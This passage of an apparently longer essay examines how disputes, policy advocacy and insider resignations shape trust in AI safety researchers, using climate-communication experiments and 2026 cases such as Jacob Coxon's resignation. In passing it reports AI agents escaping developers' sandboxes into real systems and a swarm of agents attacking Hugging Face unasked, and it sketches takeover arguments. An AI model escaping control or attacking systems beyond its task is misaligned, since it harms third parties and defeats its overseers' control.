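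A survey like this can't rule out that people who already distrust experts notice contradictions more. Nagler and colleagues later addressed this problem with an experiment that randomly assigned people to see either conflicting or consistent news about several health topics, then showed everyone messages about uncontroversial healthy habits. People who had seen the conflicting news were less receptive to the later messages, even though those covered different topics.

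The AI safety field could suffer something similar. A public fight over extinction might make people discount a warning about AI-assisted hacking that both sides accept. The comparison is loose, because nutrition advice affects what people eat every day and most people had heard it for years before they got fed up with it. A public dispute can also hurt an established field, but it may help a marginal one. A few credentialed scientists made a settled conclusion look open when they disputed climate change. Hinton and LeCun's disagreement about extinction instead makes an idea that many people thought absurd look like something serious scientists argue about.

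### LeCun's dissent

LeCun has argued for years against the fear that AI could cause human extinction. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his reasoning from an interview on the Lex Fridman podcast. He expects AI to improve gradually, which would give engineers time to fix problems as they appear. He also argues that new technologies have always led to countermeasures. If a hostile AI tried to manipulate someone, that person's own AI assistant would block it, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Finally, he thinks breakthroughs spread through the industry so quickly that no single company or AI would keep a decisive lead.

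LeCun has not softened his position. Forlini (2026) interviewed him for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* in October 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control. LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed-off environments in which developers run software they don't trust, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, whose title quotes LeCun on Dario Amodei. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that at a press event in Seoul on 12 October he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI was safer than building jets. He made an exception for mathematics and software, a large one in 2026, but said that elsewhere current AI only reproduces knowledge that people already have.

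Part of LeCun's confidence comes from his technical judgement that large language models are a dead end. His company, AMI Labs, is building "world models" instead, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. Alexander notes that the one unworried pioneer runs a $3 billion AI company, and LeCun does gain if investors agree with him about language models. However, he was already criticising the models when he worked for Meta, which was spending heavily on them, so self-interest is not a very good explanation.

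Koçak and colleagues compare his reasoning with that of Roman Yampolskiy, one of the most pessimistic public voices. Yampolskiy thinks that controlling a superintelligence forever is impossible, like building a perpetual motion machine, because the most complex software ever written would have to stay free of bugs for a century or more while changing its own code. A company can recover from an ordinary security failure, but people could not try again after a failure that caused human extinction.

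LeCun and Yampolskiy agree that extinction would be unacceptable, and they broadly agree about what current systems can do. They disagree about whether dangerous abilities will arrive slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun's appeal to history is weakest on recovery, because every past countermeasure came from people who had survived the problem. His explanation of the recent incidents is also incomplete, because an insecure sandbox explains how an agent got out but not why it then did something harmful. The weakness in Yampolskiy's argument is that he asks for a permanent guarantee of safety, and showing that nobody can give one doesn't show that disaster is likely.

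### Pinker and Alexander

The most widely read dispute of autumn 2026 was between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander, neither of whom builds AI. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist and one of Fahy's eight celebrity scientists, has long been sceptical of extinction scenarios. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, co-wrote *AI 2027*. They had disagreed since at least June 2022, when they joined an email debate about GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* records that Pinker was more struck by GPT-3's blunders and Alexander by its abilities.

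On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, complaining that Pinker had called people like him paranoid and preposterous. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He said that staged debates were "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", because they reward clever insults and depend on who is in the audience. He apologised for any offence but stood by his view that most doom scenarios were preposterous.

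Pinker mainly argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, which take time however clever it is. He thinks people who fear extinction instead treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit, from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replies that his own case needs no theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that later models will be smarter still, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of human ability. He adds that mental abilities tend to rise together in humans, in other animals and in successive AI models. He also argues that Pinker's record counts against him, because in 2022 Pinker doubted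 that larger models would overcome GPT-3's simple errors, such as failing to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 did this sum easily, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics.

Alexander makes the stronger case in this exchange on whether AI will keep improving, but he doesn't fully answer the point about experiments. An AI that could out-think every biologist might still have to wait for cells to grow, which could slow both its benefits and its dangers. Greater ability also doesn't settle what an AI would want. Pinker has pressed the question of whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, and Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, puts that question at the start of a podcast interview with him. AI safety researchers usually reply that an AI could seek power without such a desire,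 because money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal.

Pinker also objects to the method behind these worries. In a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he accused worried people of building long chains of abstract reasoning on dubious assumptions, without drawing on what biology, psychology and the history of technology have taught. He returned to the subject in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Alexander has put the chance that AI kills everyone at between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such numbers "moods with decimal points", a phrase that Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, counts in Pinker's favour. The complaint is fair insofar as nobody can derive these figures from past cases, but it applies equally to a confident estimate near zero.

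Robbins also notes that both men think AI is dangerous and should be regulated, and that neither wants to ban it. Readers could easily miss this agreement, because Alexander called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable and said he would enjoy watching him squirm on stage. No one has measured how the quarrel affected its audience, but a month of accusations could well have reduced trust in both men, whatever the quality of their arguments.

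### What the two sides disagree about

Koçak and colleagues looked for the same kind of common ground across many more people. In a study first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, they had language models break down what guests said about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. The models sorted each premise, including unstated ones, into one of five types. The researchers then compared more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. In 82% of the pairs, the conclusions contradicted each other.

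For each pair, the models looked for "root" disagreements, ones that would remain if the two speakers settled everything else. The table shows how often each type of premise appeared and how often it was the root of a disagreement about existential risk.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes (how one thing leads to another) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
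| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causes and forecasts. Pessimists most often argued that a superintelligence whose goals don't match ours would escape human control. Optimists most often saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Some added that AI would lack the drives that evolution gave animals, because people design it.

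Podcast guests are a selected group, and Fridman signed the 2023 extinction statement. Language models did most of the sorting, although two human reviewers checked a sample of 200 arguments. A fifth of the root disagreements concerned current facts. Still, a separate project that brought opposing experts together for months also traced their differences mainly to forecasts and causes rather than values.

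This is fairly good news for the AI safety field's standing, because events can settle some forecasts. LeCun's side should gain credibility if AI agents become much more capable over the next few years without serious accidents, and Hinton's should if accidents increase along with capability. Further discussion may do less, since the experts in that other project talked for months and their views moved only slightly closer.

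## Does advocacy cost scientists their credibility?

Hinton, LeCun and Pinker argue mainly about what AI will do. Many of the field's public voices also tell governments what to do about it. This advocacy can range from a general call for action to support for a named policy. The worry is that once scientists take sides, audiences will treat them as partisans and stop trusting them on the science.

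Climate scientists have debated this for decades. According to *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, supporters of activism think that quieter methods have failed and that a protesting scientist shows people how urgent the problem is. Opponents think that people listen to scientists because they seem impartial, so scientists who campaign will eventually lose their influence. *Advocacy*, which draws on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the fear that the public will stop believing the scientist from the fear that colleagues will doubt whether the scientist can still do objective work. Nearly all the experiments test only the fear about the public.

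The American climatologist Stephen Schneider gave the best-known account of the dilemma in *Discover* magazine in 1989. He felt bound as a scientist to tell the whole truth, with every doubt and caveat, but as a human being he also wanted to prevent harm. That required media coverage, which meant offering scary scenarios and simple, dramatic statements. He said each scientist had to decide what "the right balance is between being effective and being honest", and added, "I hope that means being both." Critics often left out that last sentence and presented the rest as a confession that climate scientists exaggerate. Schneider later advised colleagues to choose metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to back up short interviews with articles and books that contain the caveats.

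A scientist can ask for a policy without playing down doubt, though, or do the reverse. The experiments mostly vary what the scientist asks for, so they are poor evidence about how playing down doubt affects credibility.

### When a scientist calls for action

In the best-known experiment, advocacy did almost no harm to a scientist's credibility. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University recruited American adults (1,235, according to IFLScience). One of the researchers explained in The Conversation that each participant read a short biography of "Dr Dave Wilson", a fictional climate expert, and one Facebook post in which he promoted a recent interview.

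The post had six versions. In the mildest, Wilson reported a recent finding about carbon dioxide. In three others, he described the risks of climate change, weighed several policies, or called for unspecified action. In the two most specific, he asked for limits on emissions from coal plants or for more nuclear plants. Only the nuclear post lowered his credibility, and only slightly, according to Eos. None of the posts noticeably lowered the credibility of scientists in general.

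*Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), the journal publisher's announcement of the results, suggests that Americans object when a scientist endorses a specific position. The coal result doesn't fit that explanation, because limiting emissions from coal plants is also a specific position. It seems more likely that some participants disliked nuclear power.

The experiment was also a gentle test, because participants saw only an advertisement for an interview and Wilson was an older white man who matched the stereotype of a scientist. If the six groups were equal in size, each had about 200 people. With groups of that size, the experiment would usually detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary), but would often miss a difference of 0.15. The result therefore rules out a large loss of credibility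 from most kinds of advocacy, but not a small one.

In a 2021 paper, Cologna and colleagues reported that 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans thought climate scientists should actively push for specific climate policies. Respondents thought a hypothetical scientist who did so was less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy, and more concerned with society's interests. The support for advocacy is a little hard to interpret, because respondents may have been imagining policies they already favoured.

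In the Netherlands, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, even found that advocacy raised credibility. They gave 996 adults one of two texts in which an invented professor explained the benefits of replacing garden tiles with plants. He kept to the facts in one text and also told readers to "get rid of those garden tiles!" in the other. Readers found the advocate more credible overall, especially in his sensitivity and his care for society, though they were no more likely to feel called to action. But the advocate also admitted that the effects of climate policy were hard to calculate, and mentioned that he had removed his own tiles. His candour or his example may have impressed readers more than his advocacy did. The result may also depend on the topic, since greener gardens are among the least controversial climate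 measures.

In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) studied protest, a harder test of whether advocacy damages credibility. They had 2,856 Americans read about a climate protest that was either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience that ended in arrests. An invented environmental scientist joined the protest, endorsed it without taking part, or did not appear in the story. The scientist's involvement did not lower the credibility of environmental scientists in general, reduce support for oil and gas drilling, or increase support for the activists. Participants found the scientist no less credible for joining the protest than for endorsing it. The study couldn't show whether both lowered the scientist's credibility, because participants couldn't rate a scientist who wasn't in the story.

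### The subject and the scientist's own conduct

Scientists can seem political even when they propose no solution. In *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, Vraga, Myers and colleagues (2018) gave 808 Americans an excerpt from a newspaper opinion piece, again by the invented Dr Wilson. He warned about marijuana, climate change, flu or severe weather, without proposing a solution. Compared with readers of the flu or weather warnings, readers of the marijuana warning rated him almost half a point more conservative on a five-point scale, and readers of the climate warning rated him about a quarter of a point more liberal. Most ratings stayed near the middle, so one article did not make him seem strongly partisan.

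The effect on the scientist's credibility depended on the subject. Vraga and colleagues introduced him as a public health expert for flu and marijuana and as a meteorologist for weather and climate, so the fairest comparisons are within each pair. Warning about marijuana instead of flu lowered his credibility by 0.56 points on an eight-point scale. Warning about climate change instead of severe weather lowered it by 0.08, which could easily be chance. Across the whole sample, the politics people attributed to him did not explain these losses. But when the marijuana warning made him seem more conservative, conservatives found him more credible and liberals found him less credible.

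A scientist's conduct can also affect their credibility. *Statements about climate researchers’ carbon footprints affect their credibility* (2016), by Shahzeen Attari and colleagues, reports two large online surveys in which participants read one of 18 descriptions of a climate researcher who advised people to fly less, save energy at home and take public transport. Participants found researchers with a large carbon footprint much less credible than those with a small one, and were less inclined to follow their advice. This was true whether or not participants thought climate change was important. The closest parallel in AI is probably a researcher who warns about powerful systems while helping to build them.

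### When scientists enter party politics

The clearest losses of credibility come from party politics. In October 2020, the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president. The following summer, Zhang recruited 4,260 American adults for *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023). Half saw a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

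Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. Biden supporters' trust rose by only 0.11 and 0.05. When Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new Covid-19 variants, about 23% of the Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s, compared with 37% of those who had read about the design. There was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate, so the journal's editors probably lost readers' trust without winning Biden any support.

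Zhang also found that Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general fell by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations, roughly 15–25% of the fall for *Nature* itself. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reanalysed the data and confirmed the damage to *Nature*, but found weaker evidence of damage to other scientists. Kotcher's experiment would probably have missed a spillover this small, so its result doesn't really conflict with Zhang's. Zhang also cautions that people may treat a journal as famous as *Nature* as a stand-in for science itself, and would be less likely to treat a lesser-known journal that way.

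Individual scientists also lose credibility when they express political views. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) analysed the Twitter posts of almost 98,000 American academics and found that 44% had taken a position on at least one of five political issues, such as abortion or immigration, between 2016 and 2022, compared with only 7% of other American users. They then showed 1,700 Americans profiles of invented academics, with posts based on real tweets. The table shows how much lower participants rated each kind of partisan academic than a politically neutral one.

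| Academic's posts | Loss of credibility | Loss of willingness to read their opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% | 42% |
| Moderately Republican | 9% | 8% |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% | 4.5% |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% | 10.7% |

A second sample of 2,000 people showed the same pattern. The gap between Republican and Democratic scientists depends partly on who rates them. Democrats trusted neutral and Democratic scientists about equally, while Republicans generally preferred moderately Republican ones. Alabrese and colleagues also tested 135 journalists, many of them liberal, who rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones and Democratic scientists only 5% less. The 5% difference could be due to chance. Because journalists choose which scientists to quote, scientists who lose credibility with them can also lose access to readers they never offended.

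Party labels also make people pay less attention to expertise. *Public perception of scientists* (Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum, 2023) asked 1,005 Americans to choose between pairs of invented scientists for a local advisory board. Most participants cared about the scientists' field and employer, but both mattered less to participants who also saw the scientists' party. Overall, participants preferred scientists who belonged to neither party.

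### Why the results differ

Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues reviewed the climate research in *Climate advocacy and activism by scientists* (2026) and concluded that the effects of advocacy depend on the scientist, the audience, the form of advocacy and the political setting. When effects appear, they tend to be modest, according to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*.

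The effect of advocacy on a scientist's credibility depends partly on whether the audience already opposes what the scientist supports. A general call for action gives people little to oppose. Supporting a specific policy gives its opponents a reason to doubt the scientist, and endorsing a party can do the same for half the country. This explains why Wilson could ask for limits on coal emissions with no measurable loss of credibility but lost some over nuclear power.

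It may also matter that Wilson was fictional. He had no track record or opponents, and no newspaper shortened his statements. Participants rated all his posts as more scientific than political, which a real scientist on a talk show could hardly count on. Real scientists may also have a reputation that helps them, although *Nature*'s prestige did not protect its credibility.

Small losses of trust may add up over hundreds of posts, or audiences may get used to a scientist's opinions. Zhang's results somewhat support the second possibility. Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had. But Zhang measured trust only once, so nobody knows how long the loss lasted.

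### From one sentence to airstrikes

None of these experiments involved an AI researcher, so applying their results to AI is an inference. They suggest that general warnings do little harm to a scientist's credibility. The one-sentence extinction statement of 2023, which names no policy, resembles Wilson's general call for action.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had asked for far more two months earlier. He had not signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little. In *Time* on 29 March 2023, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, the computations that produce the most powerful models. He wrote that governments should track every advanced chip sold and be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. At a White House briefing the next day, a Fox News reporter quoted his prediction that everyone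 on Earth would die, and people in the room laughed. Critics accused him of promoting violence. Yudkowsky replied that he meant states enforcing a treaty and that he opposed violence by individuals.

That distinction was in the article, but it was easy to lose because an airstrike is more memorable than the treaty it is supposed to enforce. Schneider's advice to back up short statements with longer ones helps little when the short statement contains the most alarming part of the proposal.

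Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had room for caveats in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, but its title expresses little doubt and its demands are as strict as those Yudkowsky made in *Time*. They want an international treaty to monitor powerful computing clusters, and suggest a limit as low as eight of the best chips of 2024 for anyone outside the monitoring system. They would also ban publishing research that makes AI more powerful or efficient. Countries would have to be ready to use force against a data centre that broke the rules.

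The book became a bestseller, and reviewers disagreed sharply. The *Guardian*'s reviewer found it clear but its conclusions hard to accept. *New Scientist*'s called its arguments fatally flawed, and the *New York Times*'s said it read like a Scientology manual. Some people with experience of government were more receptive. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction but thought the proposals deserved serious consideration. His endorsement shows that a sceptic can take a drastic demand seriously, but the publisher chose to print it, so it doesn't show how most officials reacted.

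Some people who are themselves worried about AI criticized the policy more harshly than Shanahan did. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, thought the first two parts of the book were the best explanation of the danger for a general audience. He recommended the book, but thought the last part, on policy, was bad enough to skip. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, was disappointed by both the arguments and the policy. Shlegeris's response is more interesting here because he rejected the policy but still respected the explanation.

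The general public may separate the two less easily. Surveys of the Harvard audience that heard the book's case can't settle this, because those listeners were already unusually worried. Judging by the experiments, a call for airstrikes would probably damage credibility more than a call to slow AI development, which many researchers already favour, but how much more is a guess. Readers can object to Yudkowsky's certainty, his manner or his policy, and the reviews don't show which did the most harm.

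Asking for less could also damage Soares's credibility. Someone who says that AI will almost certainly kill everyone and then asks for better reporting rules may seem insincere, much like a climate researcher who tells people not to fly but flies every week. Soares argued before the book came out that people took the danger more seriously when he stated it plainly and without embarrassment. His evidence is personal experience, and he probably hears less from people who were put off. Still, speaking plainly is a reasonable answer to Schneider's dilemma for someone who honestly holds a dramatic view.

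### Experts or influencers

In 2026 some AI safety campaigners urged researchers to stop posting opinions on other political subjects. They distinguish influencers, whose followers want their views on everything, from professionals, whom people trust on one subject. They argue that a professional who takes sides on an unrelated controversy will probably change nobody's mind and will lose the part of the audience that disagrees. Opponents can also use the remark to discredit colleagues, which would be damaging while concern about AI still crosses party lines.

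The campaigners cite an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton made several political digs in front of Senator Bernie Sanders. Sanders probably agreed with some of them, but he kept steering Hinton back to AI. The campaigners think Sanders understood that a Nobel laureate was more useful to him as an expert on AI than as another political commentator.

This advice leaves researchers free to speak about AI policy. Those who give it make a specific demand themselves, an international ban on superintelligence. They are asking researchers to stay out of other controversies so that they remain credible on the one they know something about. The results from Zhang and from Alabrese and colleagues support them fairly well, since party politics reduced credibility more than most climate advocacy did.

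Critics reply that audiences will work out a speaker's politics anyway. If, during an argument over a protest, a doctor says only that large gatherings spread disease, listeners are left to guess which side the doctor is on and may assume the worst. These critics think it is better for experts to give the evidence, then state their opinion and label it as one. Some add that supposedly neutral experts have lost public influence in recent years while outspoken influencers have gained it.

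The critics are right that people guess at researchers' politics, since readers in Vraga and colleagues' study did so from the subject of a single article. But the guesses were mild, and in Alabrese and colleagues' study, moderate political posts reduced academics' credibility much less than strong ones did. Suspected political views therefore do less damage than views a researcher has posted about many times. The critics have a better case on open labelling. Van Sebille and colleagues cite earlier research in which a persuasive tone lowered trust in scientists only when it clashed with what the audience expected, and did no harm when the scientists were open about their motives. Goodell similarly advises scientists to say in what capacity they are speaking.

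Another objection is that the field could have outspoken members in both parties, so that people who turn away from one could listen to another. This might work if people followed several AI safety researchers, but many will hear from only one, and the field has too few well-known members to be sure of reaching both sides.

The campaigners suggest that researchers show they understand each side's position and then explain how it bears on the risk, without joining a side. Researchers can do this in an interview about the economy or relations with the United States, but it is much harder when the parties divide over AI itself. If a legislator asks whether to vote for an AI safety bill that only one party supports, a plain answer is both expert advice and a partisan position.

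## Are warnings from people inside AI companies believed?

A financial interest can make people trust a speaker less, just as party politics can, and many AI safety researchers own shares in the companies that employ them. Some critics think these researchers' warnings are advertising. Other listeners find the warnings more convincing than an academic's, because the researchers have seen the technology up close.

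### How a speaker's interests change what a warning is worth

A warning is evidence of danger only if the speaker would be less likely to give it when there was no danger. Under Bayes' rule, the listener multiplies their prior odds of serious danger by how many times more likely the warning is if the danger is real than if it isn't.

A listener might put the chance of serious danger at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. A speaker who profits from alarm might warn with probability 0.6 if the danger is serious and 0.5 if it isn't. That warning is 1.2 times as likely if the danger is serious, so the odds become 1.2 to 4 and the listener's belief rises only to about 23%. A speaker who stands to lose by warning might do so with probability 0.6 if the danger is serious but only 0.1 if it isn't. That warning is 6 times as likely if the danger is serious, so the same listener's odds become 6 to 4 and belief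 rises from 20% to 60%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real probabilities.

Both speakers are equally likely to warn of a real danger, but the one who profits gives five times as many false alarms. People therefore look for a costly signal, an act that is more believable because someone who didn't mean it would lose too much by doing it. Resigning from a well-paid job is a costly signal, but just saying that you would give up the money isn't. An Axios *Scoop* of August 2026 describes Anthropic asking job candidates how they would feel if its stock went to zero. Anyone who wanted the job badly enough could give the answer they thought the interviewer wanted. One candidate admitted that he would be unhappy, and wrote that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer".

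Even a warning that someone gave up a job to make is weaker evidence than it looks when many others could have made it. Imagine a company with 1,000 employees, each of whom would independently quit and warn the public with probability 0.6% if the danger is serious and 0.1% if it isn't. Any particular employee is six times as likely to quit if the danger is serious. But the chance that at least one of them quits is 99.8% if the danger is serious and 63% if it isn't, so a listener who thought there was a 20% chance of serious danger should raise that only to 28% on hearing that somebody has quit. A large industry will produce a few alarming resignations whether or not the danger is serious. Several resignations at one company, or one whose warning colleagues confirm, are harder to explain away.

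### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself.

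In the most quoted of the thread's seven posts, Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030 or so, and that this was not a marketing stunt. If anything, he added, executives softened their language for the press and admitted their fear in private. He thought Anthropic understood the stakes but kept racing because it trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He said a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

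*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought the two companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure around it. He didn't accuse either company of faking that work. He later said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners.

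Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the software blogger paddo (2026). When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, his post got about 6 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's post about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million. A view means only that the post appeared on a screen. Coxon's post had roughly one like for every 200 views.

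According to paddo, this warning spread when earlier ones hadn't because Coxon's colleagues confirmed what he said. Less than two hours after Coxon's post about extinction, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here" and gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade. He thought the company was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, or making sure it has the goals people intend. By 10 September his reply had 40 million views, compared with 24 million for Coxon's post. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings from nine current and former insiders, including Anna Wang of Anthropic, who had also worked at Google DeepMind and called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers".

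This looks like a preference cascade, in which people start saying what they privately think once they see others do so, but there are other plausible explanations. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems, as MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) recounts, so the public was already uneasy. Coxon had also prepared for the thread by speaking to the *Wall Street Journal*, which published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before the thread appeared.

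### Amodei's answer and the press

Four days later Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower AI development. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with access much like an employee's, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to bringing in the evaluators.

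In a CNN interview on 13 September, Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. The same day, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quoted him as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. They agreed about the danger but not the remedy, since Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". This is a little harsh, because evaluators with that much access could find something embarrassing. But Amodei writes that coordination would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so most of his plan isn't a costly signal.

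Journalists mostly accepted that Coxon meant what he said but raised other objections. Forlini (2026) complained in *Fortune* that he hadn't told readers what to do. Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* cited war and greenhouse gases against his claim that no other human activity was so dangerous. Zeteo asked the insiders who agreed with him what had taken them so long. Within days, some people also questioned his motives, and Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, asked whether whistleblowers should be trusted at all.

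Coxon's lack of a financial stake affected how the press covered him. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* is as mocking as its headline, but it opens by stating that he doesn't stand to profit if his statements raise Anthropic's value.

### What Coxon and Kokotajlo put at risk

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, or become his to keep. By leaving, he gave up his salary and the shares he expected to receive, and he said he was leaving the industry. Other reports put his time at Anthropic as low as six weeks, which would mean he left more than four months before his first shares vested.

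He still owns equity in OpenAI. He is right that he has nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation," but if frightening talk makes AI companies look valuable, his OpenAI shares could gain too. However, he also accused OpenAI by name and suggested a ban that would probably make those shares worth less. The stake is a reason to call his sacrifice partial, though it doesn't do much to explain what he said.

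Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 is clearer evidence of sincerity. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, which Alexander says could have cost him $2 million. OpenAI withdrew the threat that May after journalists reported it, so he could keep his shares. This only slightly weakens the evidence, because he expected to lose the money when he refused.

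The two men also risked money for different reasons. Kokotajlo risked his so that he could criticise OpenAI freely. Coxon gave up his first shares by leaving early. He could have collected them and published the same thread in November, but his warning would have been less believable. His choice suggests that he thought the matter urgent, though an activist who wanted the most publicity might have chosen the same week.

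Employees who spoke up and stayed took a different kind of risk. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival, but this is easy to say without meaning it, like a good answer in a job interview. Hubinger's statement that his employer had no adequate plan is more persuasive because it could have embarrassed the company shortly before it sold shares to the public.

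### The case for suspicion

The most common charge is that the warnings are marketing. A company that warns its product might overpower humanity also implies that the product is capable enough for ordinary business work, such as handling a client's accounts. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that Anthropic already has a marketing department and "it is called 'existential risk.'" The sums involved are large enough to distort judgement. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time Amodei was writing, and Fortune's *Dario Amodei* page reports that the company's seven cofounders are splitting $200 billion. In the strongest version of the charge, nobody has to lie. A company can recruit people who sincerely think AI is about to become all-powerful, let them talk, and profit when investors believe them.

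Critics also argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already does. Ball makes a subtler version of this argument in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He thinks the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate by presenting itself as a group of geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand. When the main question is whether a future superintelligence will kill us, the people building it seem to be the only experts, even though many others know as much or more about what AI does to workers or schools.

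Critics also suspect regulatory capture, in which established companies shape regulation to suit their own interests. As Ough explains it, public fear leads to regulation, the leading companies help to write it, and new competitors then can't afford to comply. Amodei's plan lends this charge some support, because he wants the leading companies to agree on limits to their own progress. He says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging", presumably because competition law exists to stop rivals from making such agreements. The suspicion predates his essay. In an interview covered by Fortune (2025) in July 2025, he angrily denied a suggestion by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, that he wanted AI left to Anthropic alone.

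Karpf makes the most careful argument of this kind in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and he grants that the concern is genuine. But he doesn't think the head of the leading company should decide how fast the whole industry develops AI.

The last charge concerns who spread Coxon's message. Parker Thayer, who researches political funding, found that AI safety advocates' accounts amplified the thread in its first minutes. He traced many of them to overlapping funders, including Coefficient Giving, which distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, partly financed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Both men have invested in Anthropic. Thayer thought the aim was to win support for strict AI laws. Elon Musk agreed and called it a "psy op".

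*Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) gives biographical details that most reports left out. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly taken money from effective altruist funds. In 2022 he reportedly received $20,159 from a scholarship programme funded by Moskovitz's foundation, though records confirming the figure no longer seem to be public. He then went to work at OpenAI. Goertzel, who has spent his career trying to build human-level AI, concludes that Coxon was already a believer when he entered the industry, rather than a programmer frightened by the work, but still calls his fear heartfelt.

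### How much does Alexander's reply answer?

In October 2026, Alexander argued that the stories of a corporate plot are "clearly false". His reasons are that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that company heads gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such plots would be "incredibly dumb".

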